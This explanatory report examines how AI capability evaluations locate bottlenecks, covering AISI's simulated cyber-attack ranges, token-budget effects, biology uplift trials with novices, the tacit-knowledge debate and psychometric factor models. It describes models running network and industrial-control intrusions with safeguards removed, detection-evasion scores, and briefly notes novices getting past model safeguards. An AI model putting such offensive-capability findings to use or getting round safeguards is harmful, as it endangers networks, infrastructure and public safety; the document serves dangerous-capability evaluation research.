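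The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%. A 59% gain would take Opus 4.6 to about 15.6 steps, which fits the average of 16 that AISI gives elsewhere.

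Some steps take much longer than others. The best single run in the paper completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. AISI estimates that those 22 would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole range, or 43%. By that estimate, the completed steps take a person about 16 minutes each on average, and the remaining ten about 48 minutes each. A model can therefore complete two thirds of the steps and still have most of the work left, and three more steps near the start may represent less progress than one more near the end.

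Weighting steps by human time would help, but the times are uncertain too. The paper estimates 14 hours for the whole range, while AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates 20. Human time is also only a rough guide to difficulty for models, which struggle with some tasks that experts finish quickly and easily complete some that take experts a long time.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, taking over the network in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average across all ten. If each finished run counts as 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18, a little past halfway. A model that stopped at step 22 every time would have the same average but would never take over the network.

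AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in development) finished 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. Chance alone could produce this difference. If two models each had a 45% chance of finishing an attempt, their totals would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. Cooling Tower, the institute's other range, provides better evidence that the later checkpoint was stronger, because no model had completed it before.

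### When the budget runs out

An evaluator needs to know why a run stopped before interpreting where it stopped. Suppose an agent can do every step of a long task but uses 3 million tokens on each. With a budget of 10 million, it will always run out during the fourth step. Its record will show that it always completes the first three steps and never the fourth, just as if it lacked the skill the fourth step needs.

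AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the cyber range The Last Ones until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every model at 10 million would have concluded that none could carry out the whole attack, and might have looked for a missing skill.

On AISI's cyber puzzles and a set of METR software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks, which are often the most worrying, without affecting short ones. AISI estimates the length of task, in human time, that the leading models complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget for each task from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that estimate from about 2 hours to about 14.

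The same thing can happen on shorter component tests. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so evaluators who keep a cap that barely affected one generation may seriously underestimate the next generation's ability. The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold.

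Raising the budget can distinguish the two kinds of failure. If runs get further each time, the budget was at least part of the problem. If they keep stopping in the same place, something else is probably stopping them. For this reason, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators publish a curve of performance against compute rather than one score. Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens, so its three completed runs out of ten understate what it could do.

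A level curve is weaker evidence than it looks because, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, a limit on the number of turns or poor handling of the agent's memory can also flatten it. But extra compute does not always help, even when the set-up allows for it. On a medical benchmark in the same research programme, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Gains seem to be largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it fails.

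A small budget may also be the right one to test. Bottlenecks depend on an actor's resources, so if the threat model describes someone who has the resources for only a short run, a failure with few tokens is a real limit for that person. McFadyen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to measure both ends of the curve, because the low end helps show what people with few resources could do with a model and the high end what a well-funded group could do.

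### Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. The best models up to February 2026 completed 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average, and no run got past the third. Mythos Preview later became the first model to finish The Last Ones, but it failed to finish Cooling Tower in the same round of tests.

Mythos Preview had got stuck in the IT sections of the range, which involve ordinary computers and networks. AISI therefore warned that its failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial systems. Because attacks on these systems can do physical damage, people could easily have found it reassuring to conclude that the model could break into office networks but lacked the specialised knowledge for industrial ones.

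Such a failure reveals very little about the later steps. A model that cannot get through the IT sections of Cooling Tower will fail the range regardless of its industrial skills. These runs ended before reaching the industrial steps that the range was designed to test.

The same model completely took over The Last Ones, an IT network, in 3 of 10 attempts, so "IT skill" is probably not a single ability that a model either has or lacks. The IT sections of Cooling Tower may have required something that The Last Ones did not, or they may have been harder versions of the same tasks. Limited compute may also have played a part, since AISI expected performance to keep rising with a larger budget.

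The later checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which gave the first direct evidence about the industrial steps. The model's success rate on those steps is still hard to estimate because AISI reports how many runs finished but not how many reached the industrial part. The rate could be anywhere from 30%, if all ten runs reached it, to 100%, if only the three successful runs did.

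The improvement from one checkpoint to the next also doesn't show that industrial skill improved. Suppose both checkpoints could complete the industrial steps 60% of the time, but the earlier one got through the IT sections only 2% of the time and the later one 50%. The chance of finishing would rise from about 1% to 30% with no change in industrial skill. It is equally possible that both skills improved. An observer who looked only at completed runs would see a sudden leap in industrial hacking in either case.

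More runs would eventually settle the question, but if 2% of runs get through the IT sections, it takes about 500 runs to observe ten attempts at the industrial steps. Starting the model beyond the IT sections would produce ten attempts from ten runs. However, a model that starts halfway has not gathered the information it would have picked up along the way, so testers have to decide how much of it to provide. Too little makes the industrial steps look harder than they are, and too much makes them look easier.

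Step counts would not have prevented the misreading. A score of one or two steps out of seven looks like poor performance on the whole range, but it only covers the first few steps. Reporting how many runs reached each step, and how many of those completed it, would be clearer. A step that no run reached would then be left blank instead of scored as zero.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, removes one of the simplifications in the earlier two. The designers of The Last Ones deliberately left a weak route for models to find. Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, has stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in the test, solved the range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs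 that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved it. All three models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions.

The institute had spent five months building the range and expected it to last much longer. Both Astra models succeeded every time, so the better one can be identified by run time and cost but not by success rate. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

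An evaluator can learn more about the components from a perfect score than from a zero. A chain cannot succeed more often than its worst step, so a model that always finishes must be reliable at every step it had to take, at least with the retries that each run allowed. Twelve runs leave some doubt, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are much less informative, because one impossible step, a moderate weakness at many steps, or the budget could explain them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI thought Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

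*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from another organisation, Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra and Sol on short challenges that each test one kind of skill. In simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100% of the time and Sol 94%. Their success rates were 100% and 85% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 52% and 51% in avoiding detection. These scores alone would suggest that the two models are fairly close, but one solved Zero Energy in every completed run and the other never did.

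| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation (Irregular) | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation (Irregular) | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion (Irregular) | 51% | 52% |
| Zero Energy, completed runs (AISI) | none solved | 11 of 11 solved |

Small differences may partly explain this because they compound. A model that succeeds at each step 85% of the time gets through twenty in a row only about 4% of the time. A score of 100% on short tests also doesn't show how much more a model could do. But the whole task may need something that the short tests leave out. AISI observed both Astra models treating the range as an open research problem by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. It had not seen this in any of its ranges before. Testing one known skill at a time gives a model little reason to work this way.

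GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the Zero Energy range even though its score for avoiding detection was unchanged, which suggests that success there did not depend much on whatever Irregular's evasion challenges measure. The range had automated security controls but no team watching and responding. Evasion might matter much more on a network with active defenders, so this result does not rule it out as a possible bottleneck.

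AISI also ran an ablation by accident. A network setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the designers had intended. The models still had no login details, but they effectively began as attackers with a foothold inside, so they didn't have to break into the outward-facing machines first. Their perfect scores therefore apply only to the stages after the break-in. For a model starting from outside, the success rate would be roughly the chance of getting in multiplied by something close to 1, and these runs provide almost no information about that chance. AISI deliberately gave models initial access in The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, so none of the three ranges has yet measured the break-in stage.

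Thesis9 reports that the next version of Zero Energy will do this deliberately, with one starting point outside the network and another with a foothold inside. Comparing success rates from the two will help isolate the step of getting in. If a model succeeded in 90% of runs from inside and 30% from outside, its chance of getting in would be about a third (30% divided by 90%), provided that the foothold AISI supplies is about as useful as the one the model would have gained itself.

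## What uplift trials reveal about the limiting step in biology

To find out how much a model would help people learning laboratory work, researchers run randomised uplift trials. They recruit people with similar experience, randomly assign each one to work with or without AI, give everyone the same goal and compare the results. Testers can start an AI agent halfway through a cyber range as often as they like, but a person may need weeks for a single laboratory step and is no longer a novice on a second run.

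Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in unmeasured qualities such as patience or a steady hand. If the AI group then does better than luck would explain, the AI is the likely cause. But when hardly anyone finishes, the final result contains little information. Someone who gave up on the first day and someone who failed the last measurement both count as failures. Recording how far each person got gives researchers more chances to detect an effect and shows where people stop.

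Records of which stages participants reached in an uplift trial are easy to misread. Researchers can fairly compare the share of each whole group that reached a stage. But to locate a bottleneck, they need the success rate at that stage among only the people who reached it, and random assignment doesn't make those people comparable across groups.

Suppose 100 novices try to mend clocks without a chatbot. Fifty find the fault, and 20 of those 50 go on to fit the part, a success rate of 40%. Another 100 novices have a chatbot, and 70 of them find the fault. The 50 who would have found it anyway do as well as before, with 20 successes, but only 2 of the 20 extra people can fit the part. The chatbot has harmed nobody and two more clocks are mended, but the success rate for fitting has fallen to 22 out of 70, or 31%, which makes it look as if the chatbot made people worse at fitting.

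### The Active Site trial

METR notes that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested this between June and August 2025 in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

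The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. All participants took a four-hour lesson on using AI before learning which group they were in. The trial consisted of 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

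Participants worked on five tasks: basic liquid handling, cell culture, DNA assembly, a production task and a measurement task. The middle three formed the core sequence, a harmless stand-in for a demanding virology workflow. Participants had a goal for each task and an equipped laboratory but no instructions, and they could try as often as they liked. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them. The organisers had separated the tasks, so completing the core sequence meant passing three tests rather than carrying one project from start to finish.

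| Task completed | Internet only (76 people) | AI and internet (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| Liquid handling | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) |
| Cell culture | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) |
| DNA assembly | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) |
| Production | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) |
| Measurement | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) |

The groups differ by one person on the core sequence, the main result the researchers had registered in advance. The largest gap is in cell culture, with a P value of 0.059, which means that if AI made no difference, luck would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 6% of the time. Hong and colleagues tested four tasks this way without adjusting for the number of tests. If the four tests were independent and AI made no difference, there would be about a 22% chance of at least one result this strong by luck.

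Other evidence suggests that AI helped with cell culture. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average, and successful participants typically needed three attempts in the AI group and four in the internet group. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group (P = 0.025).

The trial was too small to reveal much about the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had chosen the number of participants by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete it. Outside forecasters also overestimated the completion rates. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts, who forecast completion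 rates of 12.0% without AI and 27.0% with AI.

When so few people succeed, a trial can easily miss a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the change only 36% of the time. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would have detected it 73% of the time. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect. But the 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

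Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached each step except the final one in DNA assembly. This is weaker evidence than 21 of 22 independent results would be. Anybody who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a small early lead shows up several times. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gives an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

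Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% chance of some benefit. It remains possible that AI modestly reduces the chance of success, but a fourfold gain is very unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models.

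Multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks underestimates the share of participants who completed all three, because the same few people tended to succeed at every task. In the AI group, the product is 2.0%, but 5.2% completed all three. In the internet group, the product is 1.2%, but 6.6% completed all three. The successes overlapped partly because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt the production task.

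The trial's design rules out reading the table as a ranking of the steps by difficulty, with measurement as the hardest. The measurement task opened only at the 23rd session, so people had fewer than half of the sessions to complete it. Participants also chose which tasks to work on, so a rate may be low partly because few people tried. Since more of the AI group passed cell culture, more of its weaker members may have gone on to the production task, as happened with the clock menders. Hong and colleagues say they cannot cleanly separate AI's effect on any one task from the effects of difficulty, choice, timing and prerequisites.

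### Recounting the DNA assembly task

The trial's planners expected AI to help most with DNA assembly. They based the sample size on assumed success rates of 58.5% without AI and 85.5% with it, but the actual rates were 18.4% and 15.6%. Participants had to plan the assembly at a computer, choosing components and a method for joining them, and then carry it out at the bench. The step-by-step record of the AI group suggested that bench work was the problem. Of the 77 people in that group, 60 requested materials, 56 requested the right ones, and only 12 finished the task.

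In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, published a different account based on the participants' laboratory notebooks. Many participants whom the trial had recorded as requesting the right components had also requested wrong ones, and then used those. In their final attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination, and another four used the right components with the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked.

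| DNA assembly, AI group | Original record | Notebook recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a workable plan | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at planning | 93% | 48% |
| Success rate at the bench | 21% | 41% |

The final result is the same in both columns, but bench work is the dominant bottleneck in the original record, while planning and bench work are bottlenecks of similar size in the recount. Based on the original record, perfect planning would have raised the number of successes by only about 7%, while perfect bench work would have more than quadrupled it. After the recount, perfect planning would multiply successes by about 2.1 and perfect bench work by about 2.4.

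The 41% figure may well overstate how good novices are at the bench, because it covers only people who planned well, and they may also have been more careful or more able in other ways. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether the other 31 would have failed at the bench even with a good plan. If those 31 had succeeded at the same rate, giving everyone a good plan would have raised the number of successes from 12 to about 25. If all 31 had failed, there would still have been 12 successes, a bench success rate of 20% for the whole group of 60.

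Counting only the final attempt could also exaggerate the planning problem. A participant with a good plan might have made a mistake at the bench, blamed the plan, and switched to a worse one. The recount would then class that person as a planning failure, even though the first mistake was at the bench.

Hong and colleagues had already found independent evidence that poor advice played a part. In the transcripts, models often recommended the wrong components. The AI group made its first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates. The recounted figures cover only the AI group, so we would need the same recount for the internet group to know whether people planned better or worse with AI.

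Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made, and that they cope much better with poor prompts. A repeat of the trial could therefore show more uplift, a different bottleneck, or both. If nearly everyone arrived at the bench with a workable plan, bench work would again be the main point of failure, unless the newer models helped there as well.

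Recent tests of models without human users give only a partial idea of whether models would help a novice whose experiment has failed. The novice needs to understand the result and decide what to change. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data, because everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images. In the test by Reilly and colleagues, agents had to decide what to do next and rarely chose the right experiment. But those decisions come from real research projects and are probably more open-ended than the choices a novice faces when a standard procedure goes wrong.

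### A ten-person pilot at Los Alamos

The selection problem in the recount would disappear if everyone attempted every stage. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recommend this design in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, after running a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. They divided ten employees with no laboratory experience into two groups of five. One group had OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other had only the internet. Each person had up to two tries at a common three-day procedure that used harmless materials.

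On the first try, nine of the ten people passed day one, four of those nine passed day two, and all four passed day three, so five of the six failures came on day two. Three people in the AI group finished on the first try, compared with one in the internet group, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the AI group's favour about a quarter of the time. After the second try, four people in the AI group and three in the internet group had finished. A laboratory test confirmed the intended product for three people in the AI group and two in the internet group.

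Experts offered help to anyone who got stuck, for example by working with them on another prompt. This help let participants get through more of the procedure, but it also made the completion rates a poor guide to what novices could do alone. If participants without AI got stuck most often, the help probably also narrowed the gap between the groups.

Romero-Severson and colleagues want future trials to use procedures that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because otherwise there is little room for AI to make a difference. The Active Site trial met that condition, but almost nobody in the AI group could complete the core sequence either. Romero-Severson and colleagues also propose dividing a procedure into segments that people can start even if they failed the previous one. This would help both when the control group can complete the whole procedure and when the AI group can't.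 It is the human equivalent of supplying every step except the one under test. In DNA assembly, it would have meant giving all 60 people a correct plan and counting how many succeeded at the bench.

The Los Alamos team also noticed problems that a pass rate would not have shown. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that used voice and video, the model often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but people then complained that its long answers slowed them down.

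Romero-Severson and colleagues value such observations so highly that they advise against building uplift studies around statistical significance. With only five people in each group, they have little choice, and describing in detail how people go wrong is a good way to find candidate bottlenecks. But watching someone struggle with a model's instructions doesn't show how they would have done without those instructions. That comparison requires a control group large enough to rule out luck.

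### Novices on computer-based tasks

The clearest evidence of uplift comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study done on computers with no bench work. Researchers from SecureBio, the AI company Scale AI and other institutions gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience worked on the coding problems, usually one problem each, either with AI or without it.

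The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. Both figures are much larger than the Active Site trial's 1.4-fold estimate, even though participants in the two studies used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

Hands-on skill may account for a good deal of the difference in results, but the two studies also used different people, tasks and scoring. Some participants in the computer-based study had experience testing language models, so they may have been better than most novices at getting help from them. The laboratory trial also included a planning step on a computer, which people with AI often failed.

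The computer-based study happened to include something close to an ablation. On one long problem, the researchers gave every participant the published paper it was based on. People with only the internet scored 58% and people with AI scored 53%, so AI's usual advantage disappeared. Perhaps much of AI's value on the other problems came from finding the right information, which the paper supplied here. But the models didn't receive the paper, the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, any of which could also explain the result.

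On several other tests, the weak point was how people used the models. In a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49%, but novices using them scored 25%, below the 33% that experts scored with only the internet. There was a similar loss when members of the public consulted chatbots about medical symptoms. Better models would not necessarily fix this, although models that need less skilful prompting might.

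The novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Of the novices with AI, 89.6% did not indicate any difficulty getting past the safeguards.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Both sides of an older argument about tacit knowledge have used results like these. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by practice or demonstration and find hard to put into words. If hazardous laboratory work depends on it, a model that communicates mostly in text can give a novice only limited help. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) therefore argues that what a person can do at the bench under real constraints matters, not only what AI can do on a computational benchmark.

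Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, describes laboratory skill as something people learn from hands-on mentors, including the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate procedures need. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses the history of state weapons programmes to make a broader case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. In one Soviet case, a plant in Kazakhstan received extensive written protocols and samples from the institute that had designed a weapon, but took five years to produce it. The plant's staff gained some of the missing knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work alongside them, and they also had to adapt the protocol to different equipment and conditions.

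Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that tacit knowledge is more than a collection of tips that nobody has written down yet. Some of it belongs to people who don't know they have it, and some exists only in a team that has worked together. AI could supply the tips but not the rest. A novice also can't tell whether an AI model's advice is right, and even perfect instructions wouldn't teach the novice how to carry them out or adapt them to a particular laboratory.

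Jia, Bostock and Mak, by contrast, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They and their co-authors at SecureBio warn that biosecurity professionals may be relying too heavily on people's inexperience as a security strategy. The researchers from SecureBio and RAND who recounted the assembly task found that 31 of the 60 AI users who requested materials for it made their final attempt with a plan that could not have worked, so those attempts did not test whether they had the necessary bench skill. Some people had nevertheless taken the trial's low completion rates as confirmation that tacit knowledge was the barrier.

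People disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind. A state programme that needs several teams to produce a weapon at scale could depend heavily on tacit knowledge even if a smaller project required only basic skills. The Soviet example is therefore good evidence about large programmes but much weaker evidence about the route Jia and colleagues describe. Their argument depends on whether that route needs so little skill, which the trials with harmless tasks cannot establish.

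Before any of these trials took place, Revill and Jefferson (2023) called tacit knowledge poorly understood and inconsistently defined, and argued that information and communications technology had already eroded parts of it. The Active Site results fit that argument well. In the internet group, 42 of 76 people succeeded at cell culture without a mentor, though it was supposed to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from one. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that video can pass on some of the know-how that text leaves out.

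This counts against the idea that such skills always require an in-person teacher, but it doesn't show that they are easy. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, eight weeks and unlimited attempts, and about half of them were studying or had studied biological subjects. Completing one self-contained task after several tries is also much easier than completing it reliably as part of a larger project.

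The notebook recount gives some support to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that novices cannot judge advice. Many participants followed plans that could not have worked, and an expert would probably have noticed. But being unable to check a model's advice matters much less when the advice is nearly always right. In the computer-based study, novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

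Her other claim, that correct instructions are not enough, is harder to dismiss. Of the 29 people in the AI group whose final plan for DNA assembly was workable, 17 still failed. The notebook recount doesn't establish how many of the 17 lacked manual skill, got bad advice about the bench work, or ran out of time. A trial that gave everyone a correct plan, and gave half of them a current model to help at the bench, could separate the first two explanations. If the people with the model succeeded much more often, much of what the others lacked was knowledge a model could put into words.

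## Separating skills statistically with psychometric factor models

Uplift trials and cyber ranges are expensive, and each covers only a few models or a modest number of people. Ordinary test scores are much cheaper, and public leaderboards list them for thousands of models. Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities, has methods for inferring separate skills from such scores. If models that do well on one reasoning test also do well on other reasoning tests, but not especially well on tests of factual knowledge, a researcher can infer two latent factors (unobserved abilities) that would explain the pattern.

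An AI model's scores might show that it has plenty of knowledge but reasons badly, and so where it will probably fail on a whole task, without anyone having to run the task. This works only if the scores of AI models separate into distinct skills and the statistical formula lets a weak skill limit performance even when another skill is strong. Published work gives reasons to doubt both conditions.

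### Inferring one ability from right and wrong answers

A percentage score counts every question equally. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates the properties of each question at the same time as the ability of each test-taker. In the widely used two-parameter version, the chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

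where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The right-hand side is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 50% where ability equals difficulty.

If a question has a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 27% chance of getting it right, and a model with an ability of 3 has a 73% chance. If the discrimination is 3 instead, the chances are 5% and 95%, so a single answer is much better evidence of which model gave it.

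Nobody can observe these quantities directly, so a program searches for the values that best explain a table of right and wrong answers. By convention, the scale usually has an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. An ability of 1 therefore means "better than most models in this sample", and the same model would get a lower number in a stronger sample.

Estimating abilities this way has practical advantages over counting correct answers. Two models can take different questions and still get comparable scores. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted the formula to the results of 102 models and found that many questions with low discrimination had wrong answer keys. They also chose questions to suit each model's estimated ability, which gave more valid results on one large benchmark with a fiftieth of the questions.

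But a single ability estimate for each model cannot reveal a bottleneck. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, note that under the two-parameter formula, a model with higher ability has a better chance on every question. Real models don't behave like this. Two of those they studied differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, yet one was better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction. To find the missing skill, an evaluator has to estimate at least two abilities for each model.

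### Inferring several abilities from many tests

Factor analysis does this with scores from whole tests. In its simplest form, it describes a model's scores as

$$x = Lf + e$$

where $x$ is the list of scores, $f$ is a shorter list of the model's factors, $L$ is a table of loadings and $e$ is whatever the factors leave unexplained. A loading is the weight that a test gives to a factor. With two factors, a model's score on one test is its first factor times one loading, plus its second factor times another, plus an error.

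The program estimates the loadings from the correlations between tests. If two tests load 0.9 and 0.8 on the same factor and share nothing else, their scores should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The program looks for a small number of factors whose loadings reproduce all the observed correlations as closely as possible.

In an early analysis of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) extracted three factors from the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks. They named the factors comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word in ordinary text). A set of school mathematics problems loaded 0.96 on reasoning, 0.04 on comprehension and 0.02 on language modelling, so it measured almost only the reasoning factor. A broad exam covering many academic subjects loaded 0.64 on reasoning and 0.45 on comprehension,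 so it measured both.

Many different sets of factor loadings reproduce the same correlations equally well, so researchers choose among them with a mathematical rule that favours simple patterns. They then name each factor based on which tests load on it. A name such as "reasoning" is therefore a researcher's interpretation of the loadings, and another researcher might reasonably choose a different one.

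### Skills that compensate and skills that don't

Factor analysis adds the contributions of different skills together. On Burnell and colleagues' broad exam, a model one standard deviation below average at reasoning could still get an average score if it was about 1.4 standard deviations above average at comprehension. Psychometricians call a statistical model compensatory when strength in one skill can offset weakness in another. With two skills, the compensatory version of the item response formula is

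$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 - d)}}$$

where $d$ is the difficulty of the whole task. A noncompensatory model gives each skill its own chance of success and multiplies the chances, as with the steps of a clock repair:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_1(\theta_1 - b_1)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_2(\theta_2 - b_2)}}$$

Suppose our clock repairer already has the right part and only needs to find the fault (90% success rate) and fit the part (10%). With discriminations of 1 and difficulties of 0, these rates correspond to abilities of about 2.2 and −2.2. The abilities cancel out in the compensatory formula, which gives a 50% chance of mending the clock. The noncompensatory formula gives 9%.

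| Repairer | Compensatory | Noncompensatory |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 50% | 9% |
| Fault-finding ability raised by 2.2 | 90% | 10% |
| Fitting ability raised by 2.2 | 90% | 45% |

The repairer gains equally from practising either skill under the compensatory formula, but under the noncompensatory one, practising fault-finding is almost useless and practising fitting multiplies the number of mended clocks by five.

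In the noncompensatory formula, a small improvement in skill $k$ raises the chance of success by a proportion that depends on $a_k(1 - p_k)$, where $p_k$ is the present success rate for that skill. For the repairer, $1 - p_k$ is 0.1 for fault-finding and 0.9 for fitting, so improving the weaker skill raises the chance of success nine times as much. In the compensatory formula, the corresponding quantity is $a_k(1 - P)$. Since $P$ is the same for both skills, which one is more worth improving depends only on the weights $a_1$ and $a_2$, which are the same for everyone who attempts the task. A compensatory formula can therefore identify a skill that matters for a task in general, but it cannot represent a bottleneck that differs between a clumsy repairer and an ignorant one.

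One skill can sometimes compensate for another. A model that cannot recall a fact may be able to work it out, and one that reasons poorly may have memorised the answer. Many real tasks probably allow some compensation within a step and very little between steps. A researcher looking for the limiting step therefore has to consider which skills can substitute for each other before choosing a formula, because the formula partly determines which step appears to be limiting.

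### One general factor or several?

Researchers who apply factor analysis to AI models usually find that a model that is good at one task is good at nearly all of them. Psychologists have known of the same pattern in people for over a century, and they call the ability they infer from it the general factor. People's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores.

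The pattern is even stronger in AI models. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 and a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation. They had also expected four narrower abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. The factor model that included these abilities failed because it implied negative variances, which are impossible. Tests of ethics and law, health, and miscellaneous knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they barely distinguished between kinds of knowledge.

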